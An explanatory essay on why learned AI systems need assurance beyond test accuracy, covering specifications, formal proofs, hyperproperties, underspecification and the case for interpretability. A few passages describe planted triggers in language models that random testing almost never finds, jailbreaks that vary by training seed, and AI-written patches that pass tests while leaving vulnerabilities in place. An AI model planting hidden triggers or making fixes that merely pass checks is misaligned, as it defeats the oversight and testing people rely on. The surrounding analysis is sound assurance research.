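# What learned AI systems need beyond correctness, and what interpretability contributes

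## Correctness in ordinary software and in learned systems

Software assurance is the evidence and argument that a computer system has the properties its users need. For most of the field's history, these systems were programs that people wrote and that other people could read, test and amend. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from parameters that an automatic procedure fitted to data, so no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Image recognisers, credit-scoring models and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are learned systems. Much of what engineers know about assuring programs does not apply to them. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour in terms a person can understand, is one of the main proposals for filling that gap.

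A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that the system can be checked against it. The specification for a program that sorts numbers fits on one line: the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. A program is functionally correct if it gives the specified output for every input. Engineers also have requirements for how a program does its work, such as finishing within a second, resisting attackers, or being easy for the next programmer to change. These are quality requirements, though most of the research literature still calls them non-functional requirements.

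### The tools of software assurance

The oldest way to check a program is to read it. In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it enters the program. The reviewer must be able to trace the program's behaviour from its text and must know what the author was trying to do. Types automate a narrow part of this checking. The programmer declares that one variable holds a sum of money and another a date, and the compiler rejects any line that adds the two. This works only if variables have fixed meanings that somebody can declare.

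A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a sorting routine given 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. The tester has to know the right answer beforehand, and the program has to be divisible into parts that each do a distinct task. Programmers keep old tests and rerun them after every change as regression tests, assuming that behaviour that was correct before the change should stay the same.

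Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions either. Many of the rules a program should obey exist only in its developers' heads. A violation of such a rule is a logic bug, and logic bugs rarely trigger the crashes and other failures that automated tools detect, according to *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. So ordinary software differs from learned systems partly in degree. Most programs have an incomplete specification, but their developers could write down more of it if pressed.

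Engineers use change records and patches to deal with faults that get through. A version-control system stores which lines each change touched, who made it and usually why. If one of the last thousand changes introduced a fault, an engineer can find that change in about ten tests by halving the range each time. This depends on each change being small enough to read and having a reason. A patch is an edit that repairs a fault. Patching depends on the fault having a location and on someone being able to change the code there without breaking the rest.

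That last condition is hard to meet even for written code. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Few patches met this standard. Some fixed only part of the vulnerability, and others added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Newer models may do better, but a repair still has to remove the whole fault without breaking anything else, and passing a test doesn't establish that it has done either.

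### How far proof reaches

Proof is the most powerful of the tools, but for a long time it was the least practical because proofs took so much work to write. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification on every possible input, written in a language exact enough for a small program, the proof checker, to verify each step. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler whose makers proved it correct, take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the project behind Dafny, a programming language built for verification. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that AI would reduce this work, and that language models are unusually well suited to it because their mistakes do no harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

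Within a year that had largely come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. It turned these tests into formal properties, Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof system Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each entry point, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not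 have tried them all.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. These figures come from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same work.

A no-crash guarantee is much weaker than functional correctness. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. Proving that a library does its job requires a written specification of that job. The zlib compression code in the Linux kernel has one, a public standard called RFC 1950, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the code conforms to it. The project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, proved against a specification. The specification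 itself needed checking, since Python's real behaviour is whatever its standard interpreter does. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through this interpreter and the standard one and got the same result in 99.95% of cases. The rest were known edge cases.

Every proof also rests on a model of the machine. According to EconoTimes, the Anthropic work assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget, and a modelled version of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Bugs can still occur outside the chosen entry points or when real hardware behaves oddly. The blogger kirancodes reports that lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents built and proved on their own, had a bug in a parser that the proofs did not cover. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Their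 employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the lean-zip bug fits it.

If specification is now the scarce ingredient for written code, the position of a learned system is much worse.

### What training produces

Consider a lender whose model scores each loan applicant as follows:

score = 4 × income (in units of $10,000) + 2 × years at current address − 5 × missed payments

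The model approves anyone who scores 20 or more. The average applicant has an income of $50,000, six years at the same address and one missed payment, and scores 20 + 12 − 5 = 27. Another applicant has an income of $40,000, one year at the same address and one missed payment, and scores 16 + 2 − 5 = 13, so the model refuses the loan.

A training procedure, rather than anyone at the lender, chose the numbers 4, 2 and −5. These parameters, called weights, were learned from records of past loans, each marked with whether the borrower repaid. The procedure, gradient descent, starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. Suppose the weights are currently 3, 1 and −1, and the next record is a borrower with an income of $30,000, five years at the address and no missed payments, who repaid in full. The score is 14, so the model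 would have turned away a good customer. The procedure shifts each weight in the direction that raises the score, in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies and to how wrong the prediction was. With a step size of 0.1 and a prediction about as wrong as it could be, the weights become 3.3, 1.5 and −1. The last weight doesn't change because this borrower had no missed payments. The same borrower would now score 17.4, which is closer but still too low. After many thousands of such corrections, the weights settle at values that fit the records about as well as three numbers can.

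The correction in that step came from a single borrower, but it also changed the score of nearly every other applicant.

A neural network repeats the same operation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations. The weights stay fixed once training stops, while the activations vary with the input. The loan model has three weights, and its closest equivalent to activations is the three products it adds up, which are 16, 2 and −5 for the refused applicant. A large language model has billions of weights or more. It is trained largely by predicting the next fragment of text, and then by further rounds that reward the kinds of answer its makers want.

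Engineers test a trained model on data they held back from training. If the loan model correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid for 900 of 1,000 held-back loans, its accuracy is 90%. This score estimates how often the model's predictions will match the recorded outcomes for new cases of the same kind. It doesn't show which 100 borrowers the model got wrong, or why.

### Correct code and unspecified behaviour

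The lender's software can be proved correct like any other program. Its specification might require it to compute the formula above for any income, years and missed payments, and to approve exactly when the result is at least 20. With more effort, an engineer could also prove that the code running a large network multiplies and adds the weights as designed. But a proof that the lender's code applies its weights correctly would also hold for weights of −4, 2 and 5, and the lender would then be rewarding people for low incomes and missed payments.

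The lender wants a model that approves the people who will repay, but no engineer can check a decision against that goal at the time. The lender has only a set of examples, and these are lopsided because nobody can find out whether refused applicants would have repaid. The goal for a chatbot is even vaguer ("be helpful"), and its input can be any text.

The computer scientist Jeannette Wing expresses the difference in the notation of formal verification. Traditional verification shows that M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P", where M is a program and P is a property such as never getting stuck. Verifiers often add a description of the program's surroundings, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P. For a learned model, Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including data the model has not yet processed. The loan model does not need to work for every conceivable population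 of applicants, so D has to describe the right ones, perhaps the people who will apply to this lender next year. But describing those people requires much the same assumptions as building the model did, and a proof that rests on those assumptions may inherit their mistakes. Wing suggests checking the description of the data separately with statistical methods, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Wing also accepts that some desirable properties, including transparency and ethics, may never have a formal definition, and that verification is limited to properties that do.

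The other assurance tools run into similar difficulty because they depend on a text that people can read. Interpretability is both the ability to explain a model's behaviour in terms a person can understand and the methods for doing so. Anyone can read the loan model and see that the applicant fell seven points short, and that one more missed payment would have lowered the score by another five. People can't read a model with billions of weights this way, so researchers have to build methods to recover even parts of such an explanation. They hope these explanations can serve as evidence where a specification is missing.

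### The properties people ask for

Lists of what a trustworthy system needs were long before machine learning arrived, and it has made them longer. For computing in general Wing gives six properties: reliability (the system does the right thing), safety (it does no harm), security against attack, privacy, availability when people need it, and usability. AI adds seven:

- accuracy on data the model has not seen before
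- robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not swing the outcome
- fairness
- accountability, or who answers for the outcome
- transparency about how the outcome came about
- interpretability or explainability, which Wing treats as one property: a person can understand the justification for an outcome
- ethical collection of the data and ethical use of the results

The list ends with "others, yet to be identified". Its entries overlap and can conflict. A lender might have to give up some accuracy to get a fairer model, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

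Standards bodies have tried to formalize this. ISO/IEC 25010, the international quality model for software, has nine top-level characteristics in its 2023 edition: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Functional correctness is a sub-characteristic of the first. ISO/IEC 25059, first published in June 2023, adapts the model to AI. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a software-architecture site, lists six added sub-characteristics, including robustness, transparency and intervenability (an operator's ability to step in before the system does harm).

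The more telling change is that the standard redefines an existing entry, functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". The quality model therefore assumes that an AI system will usually be incorrect in some circumstances, which would count as a failure in a sorting program.

CEN-CENELEC adopted the 2023 text without modification as the European standard *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024). A second edition is in preparation, and voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, according to ISO. ISO is also revising the companion document on how to measure these qualities, and practitioners report that some of their worst problems are with measurement.

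Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non‑functional requirements for machine learning*, interviewed ten people with industrial experience of machine learning in the winter of 2020–21 and then surveyed a wider group, analysing up to 30 responses. The survey asked how important each of 25 qualities was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings for some of them, rounded to one decimal place and split by where the respondents worked, were:

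| Quality | Industry | Academia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Integrity of data | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Security | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Interpretability | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Maintainability | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Privacy | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Explainability | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Transparency | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Fairness | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

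Each column averages only about ten people, so the gaps between columns could easily be noise. Half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden, and all of them answered before ChatGPT existed. The high ratings for reliability and accuracy are more consistent, since they appear in every group and in the interviews. The survey defined interpretability, explainability and transparency as three separate qualities, where Wing has two. It defined interpretability as extracting knowledge about relationships that the model had learned, and explainability as how far people can explain the model's internal mechanics in human terms. Comparing such lists requires checking how each defines its terms.

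Some familiar qualities had changed meaning. One interviewee, a head of research at a security firm, said that teams maintain the pipeline that produces models, not the models themselves, which they discard when better ones come along. Another named retrainability, a requirement with no counterpart in traditional software, which covers when to retrain a model and on which data. Respondents also disagreed about what the requirements apply to. Eight of the ten interviewees set them for the model, while 72% of survey respondents set them for the whole system. Very few set any for the data.

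Accuracy has standard measures, but Habibullah and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to quantify fairness and explainability. Of the 25 people who answered the question, 19 (76%) agreed that the lack of baselines to compare results with made measurement harder. Nearly everyone (93%) said that measurements depend on context, which limits how useful one project's baseline would be to another. One interviewee, a data scientist in medicine, said the field's work on these qualities was well behind its work on functional requirements. Another, a safety expert in the vehicle industry, described using tests to decide whether a system was safe, but knew of no measure of safety for machine learning.

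## Why a test score leaves other properties open

The loan model's 90% accuracy is an average over 1,000 held-back loans. A tester can mark each prediction right or wrong without knowing how the model treated any other applicant. Most of the other properties on Wing's list can't be checked one prediction at a time. Fairness depends on how the model treats one person compared with another, privacy on how the model would have turned out with different training data, and security on the worst input an opponent can find. An accuracy score, however high, can't show whether the model is fair, private or secure.

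### Averages, pairs and worst cases

The error rate that a test estimates has a standard formula, which Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, take as their main measure of reliability:

error rate = sum over all inputs x of wrong(x) × O(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and O(x) is the probability that x comes up in use. Engineers call O the operational profile. The formula weights each mistake by how often its input comes up, so a mistake on a rare input barely changes the result. If the loan model made a disastrous decision about one applicant in 100,000, its accuracy would fall by 0.001 percentage points.

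Robustness has no such weighting. In the definition that Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, use, a classifier f is locally robust around an input x if:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x)

A single x′ that changes the output violates the property, even if that x′ would almost never occur in ordinary use. Global robustness extends this requirement to every x, so f(x) must be close to f(x′) whenever x and x′ are similar. Individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly, has the same form, except that someone has to decide which differences between people matter.

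The loan model is simple enough to check by hand. Two applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by at most $1,000 and they match in everything else. Income has a weight of 4 per $10,000, so similar applicants' scores differ by at most 0.4. This follows from the formula without testing, and it holds for every possible pair of similar applicants.

Decisions can differ even when the scores are close. For example, suppose two applicants have no missed payments and have just moved house. One earns $49,500, scores 19.8 and is refused a loan, while the other earns $50,500, scores 20.2 and gets one. Any model that approves or refuses people by applying a threshold to a continuous score will have such pairs on either side of the threshold. A workable requirement to treat similar applicants similarly therefore has to apply to the scores, or define similar applicants more narrowly, for example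 as those who differ only in their sex.

Another requirement on pairs of inputs is monotonicity, which in credit scoring means that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Regulators impose this requirement, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026). The loan model satisfies it for missed payments because their weight is negative, so another missed payment always lowers the applicant's score. In a large network, checking the sign of one weight is not enough to establish monotonicity.

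Privacy depends on how much a model trained with a person's record differs from one trained without it, and on whether an outsider could tell. In the training step described earlier, for example, a single borrower's record changed two of the loan model's three weights. Differential privacy formally limits this difference for every possible record. A tester who has only the finished model can't make the comparison, because they don't have the model trained without the record.

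For security, the sum in the error formula becomes a maximum, because an attacker sends the most damaging input available every time instead of drawing inputs from the operational profile. The security risk can therefore depend entirely on an input that ordinary customers would send once in a million years.

Other demands don't concern outputs. Suppose two copies of the loan model have identical weights, but one was trained on records that the lender collected lawfully and the other on stolen ones. They give every applicant the same score, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Such tests also can't show whether anyone is accountable for the model, or whether the lender's staff could retrain it next year.

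### Properties of sets of runs

Security researchers found these differences in ordinary software long before they mattered for learned systems. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of them. It describes a system by the set of its possible runs, where a run (or trace) is the full sequence of states in one execution. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if every one of its runs is in the set. For example, "never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because you can tell whether a run breaks the rule by looking at that run alone.

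A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies it depends on the system's whole set of runs. The classic example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs not affect what users without clearance can observe.

Checking runs one at a time can't establish noninterference, the property that a program's public output doesn't depend on its secrets. Suppose a program holds one secret bit and prints one public digit. A program that always prints 0 leaks nothing, and neither does one that always prints 1. A checker that judges each run separately must therefore accept the runs "secret 0, prints 0" and "secret 1, prints 1", since each occurs in one of these harmless programs. Those are the only two runs of a program that prints its secret, so the checker accepts that program as well. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs to see that the output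 changes with the secret.

Removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that chooses unpredictably between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the first two options, the program always prints the secret, even though every remaining run was possible before.

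Average accuracy is also a hyperproperty by this definition, because it is a mean over the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider make this point about mean response time. But we can score each run separately, so the average over a random sample of runs is a good estimate of the mean. We can't estimate noninterference this way because it isn't an average of scores for individual runs.

Engineers can still check many hyperproperties with ordinary tools. If two runs are always enough to expose a violation, they can join two copies of the system into a larger one, so that each run of the larger system contains a pair of runs of the original. The hyperproperty then becomes a trace property of the larger system. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) does this for neural networks. Its product network takes two people's data, passes each through its own copy of the model, and outputs 1 if the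 decisions differ and 0 if they match. A standard verifier then searches for a pair of similar people that produces a 1. If it proves that no such pair exists, the model is individually fair by the chosen definition of similarity. The search requires the model's weights, and in the worst case the computation it needs grows very rapidly with the size of the network.

Verifying local robustness doesn't require the second copy of the network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains that local robustness is an ordinary property of single runs, while global robustness is a hyperproperty. Once x is fixed, the output that every nearby input must produce is also fixed, so a verifier can check each neighbour separately.

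Wurm has since sorted such properties by how hard they are to decide for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative results with zero. Noninterference and a version of fairness tested by flipping one protected attribute are about as hard as certifying robustness. A planted trigger is harder because its definition has two layers, requiring that some trigger exist and that the model give the attacker's chosen output on every input carrying it. Wurm proves that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no method can settle every case with a manageable number of calls to a robustness verifier. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

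Wurm also warns that exact noninterference is the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the model will nearly always fail it, usually by a margin too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, which is harder to check.

### How far testing reaches

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In general, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A lender whose model passed the 10,000 tests and makes a million decisions a year could still have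 about 300 failures a year.

The bound depends on the tests being independent of each other, the model staying the same, and the inputs in use continuing to follow the operational profile from which the tester drew the tests. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the profile a major challenge for every safety argument of this type. A recession, for example, would change the loan model's profile.

Small tests give much less information. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test language models, has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs of each of nine models on this and two other mathematics tests, where only the random seed for sampling answers changed. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, so a lead of a few points on such a test may be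 luck.

A tester can sample pairs as well as single inputs. If the loan model also used the applicant's sex, the lender could sensibly test for fairness by drawing 10,000 random applicants, switching the recorded sex of each, and checking whether any decision changed. But if no decision changed, the test would show only that fewer than 0.03% of applicants get a different decision because of their sex, while the requirement is that none do.

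Random testing hardly helps against an opponent. Suppose an attacker has trained a language model to misbehave when its input contains one particular sequence of three tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens, which gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible sequences. A tester who tries 10,000 random prompts of 1,000 tokens each covers about ten million sequences, and has roughly one chance in 12.5 million of hitting the right one. Trying every sequence at a million a second would take about four years, or about 200,000 years if the trigger were four tokens long.

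The tester would still be right that the model fails on less than 0.03% of ordinary inputs, but couldn't infer from this what the model does when somebody types the trigger.

### Equal scores, different models

A test score also doesn't show which of many possible models training has produced. Suppose every borrower in the lender's records had lived at their address for one year per $10,000 of income. Then the weights 4, 2 and −5 give every past borrower the same score as 6, 0 and −5, or as 0, 6 and −5, so no test on held-back records can separate the three models. A new applicant has an income of $40,000, one year at the address and no missed payments. The models score this applicant 18, 24 and 6, so one approves the loan and two refuse it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that someone refused in such a case has grounds to question the decision,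 since an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the usual test gave little or no indication of which copies would do best on the pixelated images.

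Testing a model on pixelated images is a stress test, which checks a requirement that the usual test doesn't cover. Some stress tests change the kind of input, as this one does. Others split the test data into groups and compare the scores, or alter one detail of an input and look for an unwanted change in the output. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in several fields. Two classifiers of eye disease had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the real frequencies) on images from every type of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on images from a new type. Copies of the language model BERT were about equally good at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but their associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics much more closely in some copies than in others, with correlations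 from 0.3 to 0.7.

In underspecification, the data permit a good model, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. This differs from the more familiar problem of bad training data. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any accurate model trained on those images would tend to learn the same shortcut.

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding and shown how much it affects individuals. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers of medical images, in batches of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their batch, partly because medical test sets are small. The share of cases whose diagnosis depended on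 the starting weights ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models.

Seeds also affect properties that engineers can prove. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, all with about 99.5% accuracy, and used a verifier to try to prove local robustness around 100 images. At one size of disturbance, the verifier certified the networks on 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with 0.06 points for accuracy. The spread was widest at that size, but it still exceeded 20 points at the neighbouring sizes. The verifier had five minutes per image, so it may have run out of time on some of the images it didn't certify. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, that pretraining a language model again on the same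 data with a new seed changes which prompts defeat its safeguards.

Other results suggest that the problem is sometimes smaller in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, though more slowly on rare words than on common ones. Smaller models never do. In the medical study, larger networks gave more stable diagnoses where they were also more accurate.

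In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied models that predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia will return. They examined the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. The models they found agreed far more than in the theoretical worst case, where such models would disagree about a great many people. These models were short scoring formulas, much like the loan model, with rules about whether each factor could raise or lower the score. That probably left less room for disagreement than a deep network has.

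A practical response is to train several copies of the model. Lockfisch and colleagues let the copies vote and sent a case to a human expert when too few of them agreed, which made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable. But some images in the study got the same wrong diagnosis from every model, so agreement between models doesn't replace checking the property that matters. The table lists what such a check has to compare.

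| Property | What a checker compares | Average or worst case | Can outputs alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each output with the recorded outcome | Average | Yes, within sampling error, while the inputs stay of the same kind |
| Group fairness | Rates of approval or error in different groups | Average | Yes, if the tester knows who belongs to which group |
| Global robustness | Outputs for two similar inputs | Worst case | They can disprove it, but proof usually needs the weights |
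| Individual fairness | Decisions about two similar people | Worst case | They can disprove it, but proof usually needs the weights |
| Noninterference | Outputs for the same public input with different secrets | Worst case | They can disprove it, but proof usually needs the weights |
| Security against chosen inputs | The most harmful output an opponent can cause with the limit on harm | Worst case | A successful attack disproves it, but failed attacks don't prove it |
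| Absence of planted triggers | Outputs with and without every possible trigger | Worst case | Finding a trigger disproves it, but random tests will almost never find one |
| Privacy of training data | Models trained with and without one person's record | Worst case | No, though a verbatim copy of a record is strong evidence of a leak |
| Maintainability | The effort and side effects of a change with what the owner can accept | Usually average | No, it depends on the process and the people |
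| Lawful data collection | The history of the data with the legal rules | Every record | No, identical models can have different histories |

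## The argument that interpretability can fill the gap

Engineers can measure accuracy and sometimes prove robustness because both have exact definitions, which safety and ethics mostly lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that we may be unable to list every unit test a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every factor that might make a credit-scoring model discriminate. In such cases, they write, people fall back on interpretability. If a system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether the reasoning is sound.

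Written out in full, this argument has five premises:

1. People require some properties that nobody can write down completely.
2. An explanation shows the grounds of a decision, and a person can judge whether those grounds are acceptable.
3. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes.
4. People judge the model better with the explanation than without it.
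5. Their judgement leads to an action that cheaper means would not have produced.

Doshi-Velez and Kim state the first two directly. The other three must hold before anyone can rely on the argument, and whether they do depends on the method, the model and the people involved.

Suppose an employee of the lender reads the loan model's formula, sees that each year at the current address adds two points, and realises that this counts against people who have recently fled a violent partner. Nobody had written a requirement about such applicants, but the employee can tell at once that the lender shouldn't penalise them. The formula is a faithful explanation because it is the model itself. But if most employees would read it and notice nothing, it does little to improve their judgement. And if a complaint from one refused applicant would have led the lender to make the same change to the model,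 the lender didn't need the explanation.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to incompleteness in how people formulate a problem. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, which we can quantify. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, for example, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for it. The loan model's accuracy is uncertain in the same way. After the test on 1,000 loans, its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%, and a test on 10,000 would narrow that range to about half a point either side.

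A problem statement is incomplete when it leaves something out, and the size of the resulting error is unknown. The lender's test compares predictions with repayments, so testing on more loans would never reveal that the model unfairly treats people who have fled their homes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give several examples of incompleteness. Nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail. A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a system may have a bias that nobody considered beforehand. The designers of a clinical system may focus on controlling cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. Scientists who want to gain knowledge from a model can't give it a complete definition of knowledge.

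They think some systems don't need explaining. Machines sort post by postal code and systems prevent aircraft collisions without explaining anything. This is acceptable when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have come to trust a system through long study and use. Researchers on fairness and privacy have also formally defined some of their requirements, and then made rapid progress without interpretability. The case for explanations therefore weakens whenever someone finds a definition that people accept.

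### Several goals under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, agrees that people ask for interpretability when a test score fails to capture what they care about, but warns that they care about different things. Lipton finds five goals in the literature:

- **Trust.** If this only means confidence that the model is accurate, a test score is enough. It can also mean being willing to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over costs little if the model errs only where people would err too.
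- **Causality.** Researchers hope that a model's associations will suggest causes, which they can then test by experiment.
- **Transferability.** Users want to know whether the model will still work when conditions change or people try to game it. A borrower can improve a credit score by asking for a higher credit limit, for instance, without becoming any better able to repay.
- **Informativeness.** A doctor may want more from a model than a diagnosis, such as similar past cases.
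- **Fair and ethical decisions.** People want to check a decision against ethical standards, and to contest it if the reasons are wrong.

An explanation can serve one of these goals and be useless for another. The loan model's formula shows a refused applicant exactly what counted against them, but it doesn't show that staying at one address makes anyone more likely to repay. Similar past cases may help a doctor without showing anything about how the model works. Calling a model interpretable is therefore not very informative unless we also say what the interpretation is for.

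### The pneumonia model

The best-known example supporting the argument comes from a medical project that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One of the models consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

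Lipton explains that patients with asthma really had died less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat, these patients would have received less care, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

A test on held-back records could not have caught this. Suppose 8% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 8% will be right on the held-back records, because those patients got intensive care too. If the hospital sends such patients home because of the prediction, 20% of them will die.

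All five premises hold here. Nobody had written down that the predictions must stay true after the hospital acts on them. Doctors could judge the rule immediately, since they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule was part of the model, so its faithfulness wasn't in doubt, and seeing it improved the doctors' judgement of the whole project. It also led the researchers to decide against using their most accurate model on patients. That model was a neural network trained on the same records, and it might have learned the same pattern along with others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate readable contribution from each input, plus some from pairs of inputs. It learned the same pattern about asthma, but an expert could correct that contribution by hand.

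The warning came from a different model that happened to be readable, though, and nobody had explained the neural network itself. Once somebody suspected a problem with asthma, they could have tested the network as a black box by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. The readable rule was valuable because it gave them a specific problem to test for.

### Whether trust requires an explanation

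Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, treats trust as a judgement about whether a model will fulfil a contract. The contract states the data the model will work on, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. How far to trust the model is then a probability:

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

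Interpretability isn't necessary for collecting this evidence, because anyone who can run the model on any data and tasks they like can collect it without looking inside. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients learn to trust a pacemaker after checking their own pulse for a while. Interpretability also isn't sufficient, except perhaps for simple models, because understanding how something works doesn't replace trying it out. New drugs must go through randomised trials however good the theory behind them, and software engineers test programs they have already read.

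Shen's proof assumes that users can express every requirement as something a computer could calculate from the model's behaviour, which conflicts with the premise that people require things nobody can fully write down. Shen recognises that this is hard for ethical requirements, but answers that people should work on defining them instead of relying on interpretability. That worked for differential privacy. In the pneumonia project, however, defining the requirement would have meant thinking of asthma before seeing the rule about it.

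Running the model is also enough only in principle, and Shen accepts that it can take enormous effort. For instance, random prompts would almost never contain a planted trigger.

Shen also grants that looking inside a model can require little or no data, and that it lets people notice unfairness before they can define what kind it is. It is especially good at exposing limitations. For example, one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of spoons, so people who know this can predict that it will do badly on sauce without spoons. But dozens of findings that a model relies on sensible things wouldn't establish that it works, which seriously limits the use of explanations as assurance.

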